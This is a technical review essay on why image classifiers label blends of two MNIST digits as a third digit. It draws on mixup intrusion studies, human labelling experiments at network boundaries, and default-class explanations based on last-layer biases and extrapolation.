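In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on blends of just three points, at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The outer two belong to class A and the middle one to class B, so the midpoint of the two A points is exactly the B point. When the blending proportions were spread evenly, the network gave A a probability of 0.156 at the middle point and classified it correctly. When most blends were near the midpoint, that probability rose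 to 0.603 and the network misclassified the point.

In that example, B is the right answer between two As, and mixup training removed it, so a drop in misses doesn't prove that the misses were mistakes. A mixup-trained network is also a poor choice for studying third digits, because it has already been trained on what to report for blends.

On a version of CIFAR-100 cut to a fifth of its size, Guo and colleagues found that mixup with badly chosen blending proportions made the network less accurate than ordinary training did. They attributed much of this loss to intrusion, in which blends collide with real images. Their remedy uses an additional network that learns which proportions are safe. But the accuracy results show only that some blends do harm, and collisions are one of several possible reasons.

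*GenLabel* (2022) tests this more directly by comparing ordinary mixup with a version that leaves out blends that collide with a third class, on 38 datasets from the public repository OpenML. Leaving them out improved accuracy. Because the two versions differ only in those blends, this is better evidence that third-class collisions happen and matter in some kinds of data, but it doesn't establish that they are common among handwritten digits.

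The meaning of "intrusion" has also changed between papers, so their figures may measure different things. Guo and colleagues count a blend as an intrusion if it lands on any real image whose label differs from the blended label, so a blend of a 5 and a 7 that looks like a good 5 would count. *GenLabel* requires the real image to belong to a third class, which is the meaning relevant here. *Multi-Sample ζ-mixup* (2022) applies the term to blends that leave the data manifold, which is nearly the opposite. Such a blend resembles no digit, so a third label there would need one of the other explanations.

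Blending only images that are close together should reduce the problem in any of these senses. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes a form of mixup based on this idea. The idea fits the finding that misses become more common as the parents get further apart.

### A clock display as a worked example

Whether a blend comes close to a third digit depends on how we measure closeness. The seven-bar display of a digital clock gives an example that can be checked by hand. A 2 and a 5 share the three horizontal bars. The 2 also has the upper right and lower left bars, and the 5 has the upper left and lower right, so an equal blend has three bars at full brightness and four at half. The table compares this blend with all ten digits, using the design in which 6 and 9 have six bars each.

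| Digit | Number of bars | Squared distance from the blend | Cosine similarity to the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.945 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.919 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.919 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.894 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.577 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.354 |

By squared distance, six digits are equally close. A bar at half brightness adds 0.25 to the distance whether the digit has that bar on or off, so only the three horizontal bars affect which digits are closest. Cosine similarity compares brightness patterns regardless of overall brightness, and by this measure 8 is the closest digit. It is closer than either parent from about t = 0.39 to t = 0.61.

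The tie found with clock digits can occur with any images made only of black and white pixels. At the midpoint of two such images, every pixel where they differ is half bright and adds the same amount to the squared distance from any black-and-white image. The parents match the midpoint at every other pixel, so no black-and-white image can be closer to it than they are. MNIST digits are mostly black and white with grey edges, so this should hold for them approximately. Even if the midpoint of two digits looked exactly like an 8 to a person, its pixel distance to the best-matching real 8 would be about the same as its distance to the parents, and no less.

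Suppose a simple classifier for the clock display scores each digit by adding up the brightness on that digit's bars and subtracting a penalty p for each bar. On the path from 2 to 5, the 8 scores 5 − 7p at every t, and the 2 scores 5 − 2t − 5p. So 8 beats 2 once t is greater than p, and by symmetry it loses to 5 once t is greater than 1 − p. The choice of p therefore determines how much of the path, if any, is classified as 8.

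For any p between 0 and 1, this classifier labels all ten clean digits correctly. With p = 0.1 it reports 8 on 80% of the path, and with p = 0.4 on 20%. With p = 0.5 it chooses the digit at the smallest squared distance, and the stretch labelled 8 disappears. Perfect accuracy on real digits therefore doesn't determine how a classifier should treat the blends between them. As in the flat-score example, the score of 8 is constant along the whole path, but here the blend has some light on every bar of an 8.

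The example also weakens a natural test for a default class, which is whether the same digit appears between many unrelated pairs. Of the 36 pairs of digits that don't include 8, 15 have a midpoint that is closest to 8 by cosine similarity, and another five have a midpoint closest to a 9 that is not one of the parents. In all 20 cases, lighting every bar that either parent uses would produce exactly that digit. An 8 could therefore appear between many unrelated pairs simply because it contains the strokes of so many other digits.

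Which pairs produce a third digit is more informative than how many do. On a digital clock, overlaying a 1 and a 7 makes a 7, and overlaying a 5 and a 7 makes a 9. If a classifier of clock digits reported an 8 between those pairs as well, their combined strokes would not explain it.

On a clock display, the bars of a 1 and a 5 combine into a 9, but Guo and colleagues show a handwritten 1 and 5 whose blend looks like an 8. What a blend looks like depends as much on where the strokes fall as on which digits they belong to, so predictions for real digits have to come from the images themselves.

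### Measured distances to a third class

Chidambaram and colleagues measured how close blends come to real images of other classes. They took a fifth of each dataset, generated as many blends as one round of mixup training would use, and computed the distance from each blend to the images of every class except its parents' two. Nearly all the blends were close to the midpoint, since the blending proportion varied around one half with a standard deviation of only about 0.011. The smallest distances they found were:

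| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To training images | 11.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| To test images | 11.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the blends don't conflict with the original images. If a network's output can change by at most L per unit of distance between images, a real 8 and a blend labelled "half 1, half 5" conflict only when they are much closer together than 1/L. Estimates of L for deep networks are large, so 1/L is tiny compared with 11.4. Consistent with this, networks trained almost entirely on midpoints were within one percentage point of ordinary networks in accuracy on the original training images. They present this as a challenge to the suggestion that intrusion explains mixup's poor results on such data.

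The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Chidambaram and colleagues asked whether a flexible network can fit both labels, and on MNIST it can. The blend could still share most of its strokes with an 8 while being far enough from it for a network to learn a different label.

How far 11.4 is depends on how the pixels are scaled. It can hardly refer to pixels that run from 0 to 1, because on that scale a typical MNIST digit is only about 9.4 from a blank image. *Neural Expansion* reports a median length of 17.9, on a scale from −1 to 1, for the 100 label-keeping lines in its MNIST network, each of which joined two images that the network gave the same label. If 11.4 is also on that scale, a blend that far from a real 8 would be closer to it than many pairs of real images of one digit are to each other. If the pixels were instead standardized with the usual MNIST mean and standard deviation,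 11.4 would correspond to only about 7 on the −1 to 1 scale.

The distances show that no sampled blend exactly matches a real image from a third class, but a blend could still resemble one. Each distance is also only the minimum for its dataset. A single blend of two thin digits could set the minimum for MNIST while the typical blend is much further from any third class, and we can't tell from the minimum which digit that blend was near. The CIFAR distances can't be compared with the MNIST ones, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values instead of 784 and distances grow with the number of pixels.

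Distances can also be measured inside the network, where they reflect what it has learned to treat as similar. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) uses such distances to define an intrusion distance. For each blend, it finds the nearest unblended image of a class other than the parents' within the same small batch of training images, and takes the squared distance between the two sets of activations. The intrusion distance is the average of these values over all blends. On CIFAR-100, it was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five kinds of mixup.

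The paper's explanation is that real images fill only a tiny part of activation space, so blends mostly land in the empty areas between classes. If this is also true of digits, most blends are not intrusions, and the network labels them by extrapolating from fairly distant images. In that case, the usual cause of a third digit is more likely to be a default class or the shape of the decision regions than the blend's resemblance to that digit.

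The figures support this only weakly. We can't tell whether 0.46 is large or small without the corresponding distance between two real images of the same class. The search covered one batch at a time, so a closer match may have been in another batch. The networks had also been trained on blends, and that training may have moved the blends away from other classes.

A more basic problem is that the average covers every blend, including those that received a parent's label. If 5% of blends got a third label and all of them lay right next to real examples of that class, the average would hardly change. To test resemblance, one would have to take the blends that got a third label separately, measure their distance to real examples of the class the network reported, and compare it with the same distance for blends that kept a parent's label.

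## Human judgements of images between two digits

Guo and colleagues published blends of handwritten digits that look close to an 8, whereas Joshi and colleagues thought that the images their classifier labelled 8 looked like a 7. Both groups judged the images by eye and knew what the images were supposed to show. An image between two digits has no correct label, because nobody wrote it as a particular digit, so the best check is to ask people who don't know what the classifier reported which digit they see.

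If most people also report an 8, the classifier's label is a reasonable reading of the image, although the network may have arrived at it differently. If hardly anyone reports an 8, the image could still resemble one in the features the network uses, since a network can rely on patterns that people ignore.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) has examples of such patterns. The experimenters used an evolutionary algorithm to repeatedly alter images and keep those that scored best, until an MNIST network labelled unrecognizable images as digits with 99.99% confidence. In a set of 500 images, those labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The images for 3 and 8 often had similar patterns, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8. A blend of a 5 and a 7 could contain whatever pattern makes the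 network output 8 without looking like an 8 to people.

### How people label digits near a network's boundary

In *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, Vlaar (2021) compared how human volunteers and various networks classified images showing the transition from one MNIST class to another. The images came from a GAN, a generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Networks with the same accuracy on the standard MNIST test images behaved differently on these images, so the label depends on the network as well as the image.

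More accurate networks misclassified fewer of the images, and their predictions varied less between training runs on images that people found difficult. People may not have agreed on an answer for the difficult images, so the lower variation doesn't mean that the more accurate networks interpreted them as people did. The counts of misclassified images also combine images classified as a third digit with images classified as the wrong parent.

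Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected human answers on a much larger scale. To find images that people would read differently from one another, they looked where networks' classifications are uncertain. They generated the images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a digit appears. At each step, they pushed the image towards a boundary between two digits. Some images were meant to make a single network give both digits about equal probability, and others to make two networks disagree, for example with one reporting a 3 and the other a 7.

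The researchers kept an image made with a single network only if that network gave each of two digits a probability above 0.4, which left less than 0.2 for the other eight combined. For an image made with two networks, each network had to give its intended digit a probability above 0.9. The networks therefore didn't report a third digit for any of the kept images that were made with them.

In the main experiment, 400 people each completed 500 trials, choosing a digit from 0 to 9 for every image. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of them for scoring below 70% on check images. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

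For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. With six answers, that means at most one person chose another digit. In the remaining fifth of the images, typically two or more people did. Images between two digits can therefore look like something else to people even when the network involved doesn't report a third digit. But these percentages don't separate images on which people agreed on a third digit from images on which their answers were scattered, and only agreement would suggest that the image really looks like that digit.

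The results also depended strongly on the pair of digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers went to the two intended digits and each of these got at least 10%. More than 35% of the images for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, or 4 and 9 met this standard. The share was below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

The 5–8–7 path has to cross a boundary between 8 and 7, and images made to lie on a network's boundary between these digits hardly ever divided people between them. An image just on the 8 side may therefore look like a plain 7 to people, as Joshi and colleagues said of their images. It may also look like some other digit, because the result doesn't show which digit people chose.

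When two networks reported different digits for an image, Wei and colleagues measured how often people chose each network's digit:

| Network | Accuracy on MNIST | How often people chose its digit |
|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z, convolutional | 98.9% | nearly 60% |
| Small VGG, convolutional | 98.2% | nearly 60% |
| Fully connected network | 98.3% | about 30% |
| Vision transformer | 97.2% | about 30% |
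| Logistic regression, no hidden layers | 92.7% | about 20% |

The small VGG and the fully connected network are almost equally accurate on real digits, but people chose the VGG's digit about twice as often as the fully connected network's. Vlaar's finding about networks of equal accuracy therefore also holds for agreement with people. If a fully connected network reports an 8 between a 5 and a 7, that is weaker evidence that people would see an 8 than if a convolutional network reports it. The percentages come from images chosen because the networks disagreed on them, so they don't measure how often people agree with either network on ordinary blends.

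A network's uncertainty also poorly predicts whether people find an image ambiguous. Wei and colleagues measured how spread out people's answers and the network's probabilities were for each image. For the VGG network, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.08, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The way the images were selected may have lowered this figure, since many were chosen to make a particular network either evenly divided or very confident.

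Further training on people's answers raised the VGG network's correlation to 0.74 and slightly improved its accuracy on MNIST. A network of this design can therefore learn which images people find ambiguous, but it doesn't learn this from the usual training labels. *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs* calls images "universally ambiguous" if different classifiers all classify them with low confidence. The weak initial correlation is a problem for this definition because people might find many of those images easy.

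People also differ from one another in consistent ways. Wei and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network on each participant's answers, which improved predictions of that person's other answers for 241 of the 246 participants. The participants fell into eight groups whose members answered in similar ways. If half the viewers of a blend report an 8, they may be people who generally favour 8 for such shapes, so a majority vote from a few viewers can depend on who they are.

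### Images that make two networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, used disagreement between networks to find which ones classify images most like people do. If one network labels an image 7 and another labels it 3, people can't agree with both. Ordinary MNIST digits are little use for this comparison because nearly all good networks label them correctly.

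They began with random noise and changed it gradually to raise a score. For networks A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the score is

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being present. The score is only as high as the lowest of the four numbers, so a score of 0.75 means that A gives at least 75% to 7 and at most 25% to 3, while B does the opposite. No generator kept the images close to real handwriting.

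Golan and colleagues also replaced softmax with a separate output for each digit. The ten probabilities no longer had to add up to one, so a network could report several digits or none. In a matching task, thirty people looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits and rated, from 0% to 100%, how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give zero to all ten.

Most of the nine models were discriminative networks, which learn only to tell the digits apart. Images made so that two ordinary discriminative networks would disagree usually looked meaningless to people, yet one network detected a 7 and the other a 3. This happened even with a VGG network whose training had included many images that weren't digits. Confident labels on images with no visible digit therefore aren't due only to softmax or to a lack of non-digit training images.

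The Analysis by Synthesis model's ratings had the highest correlation with people's ratings over the full set of images. This model has a separate generative network for each digit and classifies an image by how probable the image is under each network. When Golan and colleagues made images that it and a discriminative network labeled differently, the result was almost always a recognizable digit that matched the generative model's label. If Analysis by Synthesis reported an 8 on a blend, we would have more reason to expect people to see one too.

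Even so, the other participants' average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any of the nine models did. On ordinary MNIST digits, the discriminative networks predicted human ratings better than Analysis by Synthesis did, so a model's agreement with people on real digits doesn't show how well it will match them on strange images.

These images are also extreme cases, because the search was designed to find places where networks disagree. A pixel blend is computed from its two source images without targeting any network's weaknesses. *Exploring the Lands Between* (Mecke, Buschek and colleagues, 2024) shows why this difference matters, using a study in which 100 people judged pairs of generated faces. Some pairs included a face a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along a path to another face, and others included a face optimized to make a recognition program accept it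 as the same person.

The distance between two faces in the generator's latent space predicted well whether people thought they showed the same person, except when one of the faces was optimized. Those faces fooled the program, but people mostly saw them as different. If digits behave similarly, networks and people will disagree less on ordinary blends than on the images that Golan and colleagues made. The path that Joshi and colleagues followed falls between ordinary blends and those images, because the classifier helped determine the path but a generator produced every image.

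### Why measured agreement varies

Agreement also depends on how an experiment measures it. Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people could decipher images made to fool networks. In two of their experiments, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and about 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. The 90% figure was the share of participants who agreed with the network, and two matches in 48 were enough to count as agreeing. By the same method, about 45% of people would appear to agree if they answered without seeing the images. The average participant matched the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

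They also ran new experiments, and the table below includes two of them. Agreement is the average share of images on which a participant chose the network's label.

| Images and answers offered | Number of answers | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial digits, from Zhou and Firestone | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Fooling images, from Zhou and Firestone | 48 | about 10% | 2% |
| Ten fooling images, other answers chosen at random | 4 | 49.8% | 25% |
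| The same ten images, other answers chosen to fit the image | 4 | 28.5% | 25% |
| Fooling images for a photograph classifier, fixed answers | 10 | 26% | 10% |

The third and fourth rows use the same images, but agreement nearly disappears when the wrong answers also fit what people see. For example, the network labelled an image with a bright orange curve "volcano". That label was easy to guess next to unrelated ones, but much less obvious next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Similarly, people who choose 8 over 1 for an image with a loop may be showing only that they noticed the loop. The choices should also include 0, 6 and 9, as they do when people can pick any of the ten digits.

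In the experiment with ten fixed answers, Dujmović and colleagues also used images from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that an MNIST network had labelled as digits. People chose the network's label slightly more often than chance on images with regular patterns, and no more often than chance on images that looked like static. So the vertical and horizontal bars in some of these images helped people only a little in guessing the label. Agreement on pixel blends could be much higher, because every blend contains two real digits, whereas these images had no handwritten strokes.

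Agreement also depended on which images people saw. For ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the fooling image that best represented its category with the one that represented it worst. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the same method had produced both sets. A test using a few printed examples of a third digit could therefore produce either result. A fair sample would include all the blends that the network labelled as a third digit, or a random selection of them.

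It would also need blends from the same parents that the network didn't label 8. People might report an 8 for 30% of the blends that the network labels 8, but also for 30% of the others. In that case, the network's label wouldn't help predict whether people see an 8, even though 30% is three times the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

Networks can agree on a label that people would not choose. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that ten networks labelled confidently and mostly identically. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time. When the other answer options fitted the image, a randomly chosen person and network agreed only about 10% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks. So even if ten different networks all report an 8 between a 5 and a 7, people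 may not see an 8, because the networks could share a tendency unrelated to human vision.

### When the generator draws the third digit

On a generated path, the classifier may report an 8 because the generator has produced one. A generator is trained to produce plausible digits, which doesn't require every image between a 5 and a 7 to look like one of the two. If the codes for some 8s lie between the codes for the 5s and the 7s in its latent space, the path will pass through realistic 8s. People and the classifier would then both correctly report an 8, and the third digit would reflect the generator's latent space rather than the classifier.

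Training a separate generator for each digit doesn't completely prevent this. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) describes a classifier built from such generators, which gives an image the label of the generator that can produce the closest match. It was 97.81% accurate on MNIST. However, its generator for 8s could sometimes closely match an image of a 5, and the classifier could then label that image as an 8.

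How smoothly the images change depends on where in the generator the interpolation takes place. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mimicry, a tool that looks for images on a classifier's boundary. Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a generator that first converts a random code into a second code with several layers. The early layers mostly control overall shape, and the later ones control finer details. Interpolating between the random codes can make the image change erratically, so Mimicry interpolates between the second codes and can mix each layer in a different proportion. Two paths between the same 5 and 7 can therefore contain different images, and an 8 may appear on only one.

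Weißl and colleagues had people assess whether the generated images were valid and whether they still showed the original class. These judgements need to be separate because an image can be a valid digit but no longer a 5, or too distorted to be a digit at all. In the first case, a classifier that reports an 8 is probably right if the image now shows an 8. In the second, there is no right answer. Weißl and colleagues found that two earlier tools produced mainly corrupted or invalid images. A study of third digits on paths like those could overstate the importance of the default-class explanation, because many of the images would give little evidence for any digit.

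Human viewers should judge the starting images too, mixed in with the other images. Mimicry discards a starting image if the classifier doesn't give it the intended label, but the classifier could accept a badly drawn 5 that people would call an 8. The third digit would then have been there from the start.

A pixel blend avoids this problem because no generator is involved, but it shows two drawings laid over each other. People can often recognize this and name both digits, whereas a standard digit classifier reports only one label. If people see a 5 and a 7 in a blend that the classifier labels 8, the blend doesn't look like an 8 to them, but the classifier couldn't have answered "5 and 7" anyway.

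In blends like those that Guo and colleagues printed, whether people see two separate digits or one combined digit probably depends on how faint each parent is and how well the strokes line up. The human studies described here used generated or optimized images, so their agreement rates don't apply directly to pixel blends. A generator avoids the double exposure of a pixel blend, but it may draw a new digit that blending wouldn't add. If a classifier reports an 8 on both kinds of path between the same parents, and people don't see an 8 on either, it would be hard to attribute the classifier's answer to the generator or to overlapping strokes.

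### Ten possible answers and no "none"

The other problem is the question people answer. Wei and colleagues made them choose one of the ten digits, the same options the classifier has, so someone who sees no digit or clearly sees two must still choose one. If half the participants answer 5 and half answer 7, the image could be a single ambiguous shape or a blend in which everyone can see both digits. Wei and colleagues' standard would count either image as a success.

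Random guesses can look like agreement on a third digit. Suppose six people see nothing recognizable in an image between a 5 and a 7, and each picks one of the ten digits at random. The chance that three or more of them pick the same digit, other than 5 or 7, is about 13%. Across thousands of such images, this would produce hundreds of apparent third digits. With 20 people guessing, the chance that at least half agree on a third digit is below one in 10,000. Six answers per image are enough to compare large groups of images, but not to establish what a single blend looks like.

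People may not guess evenly, either. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, 0, 6 and 9 each made up about 15% of the answers, while the digits from 1 to 5 each made up about 6%. But the digits weren't equally common in the images, because some pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 8 and 9, produced more usable images than others. The uneven answers therefore don't establish that people have default digits of their own. A test for human guessing habits would need images that show no digit at all.

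Wei and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in advance by filtering out images that people were unlikely to accept as digits. In a separate experiment, they asked people whether each image was a digit, kept the answers of 276 participants, and trained a network to predict those answers. The network's predictions, which they used as the filter, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with human judgements on the images. Filtering made the later answers more meaningful, but it also removed many of the images on which a default class would be most likely to appear. People may also have accepted images that they could read as more than one digit.

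Participants had no time limit, and most answers took between half a second and a second and a half. People took longer on images they disagreed about, with a rank correlation of 0.55. A fast, unanimous answer of 8 is therefore better evidence that an image looks like an 8 than a slow answer of 8 from half the participants. However, people can also answer slowly because they see two digits and have to choose between them.

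The separate ratings that Golan and colleagues used would distinguish most of these cases. On a blend of a 5 and a 7, a high rating for 8 alone would mean that people see an 8. High ratings for both 5 and 7 would mean that people can see both digits or find the shape ambiguous, and low ratings for all ten digits would mean that they see no digit. If people reject every digit while the classifier reports an 8, the difference may arise because the classifier has no "none" option. To test this, people would have to judge the same images again with a forced choice among the ten digits. If they still rarely chose 8, the missing option would not fully explain the classifier's answer.

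## Tests on unfamiliar inputs: is the third digit a default class?

If people see no digit in a blend that a classifier labels 8, the label may have little to do with the image. The classifier has to report a digit even when an image contains almost no evidence for any digit. According to the default-class explanation, it reports the same digit in all such cases.

In the last layer, the hidden activations h give digit k a logit of wₖ·h + bₖ, where wₖ and bₖ are the digit's weights and bias. If the activations for an unfamiliar image shrink to a fraction r of their usual size, the logits become r(wₖ·h) + bₖ. As r approaches zero, the logits approach the ten biases, which are the same for every image, and the network then reports the digit with the largest bias.

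How far the activations must shrink before the label changes depends on the difference between the two biases. Suppose the activations for a clear 5 add 10 to the logit of 5 and nothing to the logit of 8, and the bias of 8 is 2 higher than the bias of 5. The label changes to 8 once the activations fall below a fifth of their usual size, because they then add less than 2 to the logit of 5. If the bias of 8 were only 0.5 higher, they would have to fall below a twentieth.

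The size of 8's lead also determines the confidence. When only the biases are left and the other nine digits have equal biases, 8 gets a probability of 15% with a lead of 0.5, 50% with a lead of 2.2, and 99% with the lead of 6.8 mentioned earlier.

Earlier layers also have biases. If the activations in one of these layers fall to zero, its biases still feed into the next layer, so the rest of the network computes the default label from its constants alone.

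### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied what happens to predictions as inputs become less like the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | photographs with artificial corruptions of varying strength |
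| ImageNet photographs | artistic renditions and sketches of the same classes |
| OfficeHome product pictures | other photographs, clip art and artworks |
| Living-17 (photographs) | the same classes, but different subclasses |
| Non-living-26 (photographs) | the same classes, but different subclasses |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users that the model misclassified |
| Skin images | images of patients from other countries |
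| UTKFace portraits | blurred portraits |

To measure how unfamiliar a set of images was, they trained a linear classifier on features from a separate network to distinguish the set from the training images. The score is the average probability that this classifier assigns to each image's correct source. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

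Kang and colleagues point out that the score would be high for a subset of the training images with one distinctive feature, even though the network could classify that subset well. Digit blends would probably score close to 1 just because their strokes are grey, whether or not the digit classifier had any trouble with them.

They compared the predictions with a constant answer, the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For classifiers, they measured the gap between this answer and each prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The gap shrank as the unfamiliarity score rose, fairly consistently across image and text data, several network designs and three loss functions.

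They computed the divergence for each input before averaging, so the result is also evidence about confident defaults. With ten equally common classes, a 99% prediction for any one class has a divergence of about 2.2 from the constant answer. If the networks had switched from confident correct labels to a confident default, the average divergence would have stayed near 2.2. It shrank, so the typical prediction on unfamiliar inputs became less certain.

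Kang and colleagues also used MNIST, which was not among the eight datasets, as an illustration. As they rotated images of 6s further, the average prediction moved towards the constant answer. Rotation doesn't make the strokes fainter, so faint strokes can't have caused this drift.

### Why activations shrink, and when they grow

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how each layer processes unfamiliar activations. A trained layer's weights respond strongly to a small set of directions in activation space, and the activations of familiar images lie mostly along those directions. An unfamiliar image's activation lies less along them, so the layer passes on a weaker signal. The signal weakens further at each layer until the biases dominate the output.

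They checked each step on a small MNIST network and a larger CIFAR-10 network. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened, and a smaller share of the activation lay along the directions that the weights amplify most. They also computed each network's output with the activations at a late layer set to zero. In both networks it was close to the constant answer, so the biases of this MNIST network would not produce a confident 8 on their own.

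They also proved a version of the argument for an idealized two-class case. In a deep, wide ReLU network without biases, training tends to produce weights that respond to almost a single direction in each layer. If an input's activations miss that direction in even one layer, the output is very small. Real digit classifiers are less extreme, but the proof shows how a weak signal can arise even when the input's pixels aren't faint.

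Predictions don't always drift toward the constant answer as inputs become less familiar. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits slightly to raise the classifier's error, the images became less familiar, but the predictions moved away from the constant answer. The activations in every layer were larger than for ordinary digits. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alteration aligned the activations more closely with the weights.

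Their other exception, which didn't involve an attack, was a network that estimates age from portraits. Its predictions drifted towards the constant answer when they blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise. As they added more of this noise, the activations grew and the predicted ages rose. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

A pixel blend could behave either way. It has fainter strokes than its parents but more of them, and the crossings may activate features the network uses to recognize loops. If the activations grow where the network reports an 8, the mechanism Kang and colleagues describe can't be the reason, and the blend would be more like the portraits with false wrinkles.

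### When networks extrapolate instead

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3, then tested them on inputs outside that range. A ReLU network continued the trend, roughly along its last straight segment. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, fell back to a constant on each side, near 20 on one and 23 on the other.

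Neither value is the constant that minimizes the squared error. If the training examples are evenly spread between −3 and 3, that constant is 3, the average of x². A network can therefore give a fixed answer unrelated to the training average, and that answer can depend on the direction in which the input lies outside the training data. A digit network might likewise have one default for nearly black images and another for nearly white ones.

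Rocha and colleagues reconcile their results with those of Kang and colleagues by distinguishing two settings. If a network takes a few input values and outputs unrestricted numbers, its outputs can diverge. In a classifier, softmax keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, normalization layers limit the activations, and a distant input in a high-dimensional space leaves little more than the biases to determine the output.

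The point about softmax is weaker than it looks, because softmax limits the probabilities but not the logits. In Hein and colleagues' theorem about ever-brighter images, the probability of one class approaches 100%, which is bounded but about as far from the constant answer as a prediction can be.

The outcome can also vary between networks of the same type. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks that used another smooth unit, GELU, varying their widths and random starting weights. Fourteen diverged in both directions. In the other network, all the input weights ended up positive, so its output returned to a bias for very negative inputs.

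### The constant answer for MNIST

The constant answer of a digit classifier is easy to calculate. Let fₖ be the share of training images that show digit k, and let pₖ be the probability that the constant answer gives to that digit. The average cross-entropy loss is

−(f₀ log p₀ + f₁ log p₁ + … + f₉ log p₉)

and it is lowest when each pₖ equals fₖ. The best constant answer is therefore the list of class frequencies.

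The most common digit in MNIST is 1, which makes up 6,742 of the 60,000 training images, or 11.2% (Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2021, *Class maps for visualizing classification results*). The other nine digits average 9.9%. A network that had fully reverted to the constant answer would report a 1 with about 11% confidence, whatever the parent digits were.

This differs from a confident 8 in both the digit and the confidence. The logit of 1 would lead the average of the other logits by only about 0.13, whereas 99% confidence requires a lead of 6.8. Always answering 8 with 99% confidence would also raise the average training loss from 2.3 to about 6.1.

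Partial reversion doesn't help much to explain the third digit. Suppose again that a clear 5 adds 10 to its own logit and nothing to the others, and that the biases match the class frequencies. A 1 would overtake the 5 only once the activations had fallen to about 2% of their usual size, and by then every digit would have a probability of around 10%. At half their usual size, the network would still report a 5 with over 90% confidence.

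Confidence is therefore a quick check on this form of the default-class explanation. If the network gives the third digit 15%, the image may have provided almost no evidence for any digit. A confidence of 90% requires that digit's logit to be well above the others, because of either a bias that doesn't match the class frequencies or a response to the image itself.

### Where a confident default could come from

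The training loss measures errors on training images, none of which is empty, so training doesn't directly constrain what the network outputs when its activations are close to zero. Kang and colleagues found that this output was close to the class frequencies in the networks they examined, but this may not hold for every network.

Their theory suggests one way it could fail. For an idealized two-class network with a single bias at the end, they proved that training makes the bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the margin points, which are the training examples that the network classifies correctly with the least room to spare. If 60 of 100 margin points belong to the positive class, the bias favours that class, even if the two classes are equally common in the full dataset.

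If something similar holds for ten digits, a digit that supplies many difficult examples could end up with a high bias. The digit 8 is a plausible candidate. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network that classified 98.5% of the MNIST test images correctly, and it misclassified 8s most often. But it is speculative to infer a high bias for 8 from this, because the proof covers only two classes and a different loss function.

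The result concerns real 8s, which the network mostly mistook for a 0, 6 or 9. It is not direct evidence that 8 is the default, because that would mean the network labels images of other things as 8.

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) directly changed the last-layer biases of a convolutional network. They mixed MNIST digits with random noise in different proportions and recorded how often the network reported the right digit. When they raised the bias for a digit, the network reported that digit at noise levels where it had previously failed, and lowering the bias had the opposite effect. Both results held for all ten digits. The amount they added grew with the unit's activation, so the change both amplified the unit's response and added a constant.

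Biases in earlier layers had less predictable effects. Raising those in the second convolutional layer helped the network recognize 3s but made it worse at recognizing 0s and 1s. Raising or lowering those in the first convolutional layer almost always made it worse at every digit. It may therefore not be possible to identify a network's default class from the ten biases of its last layer.

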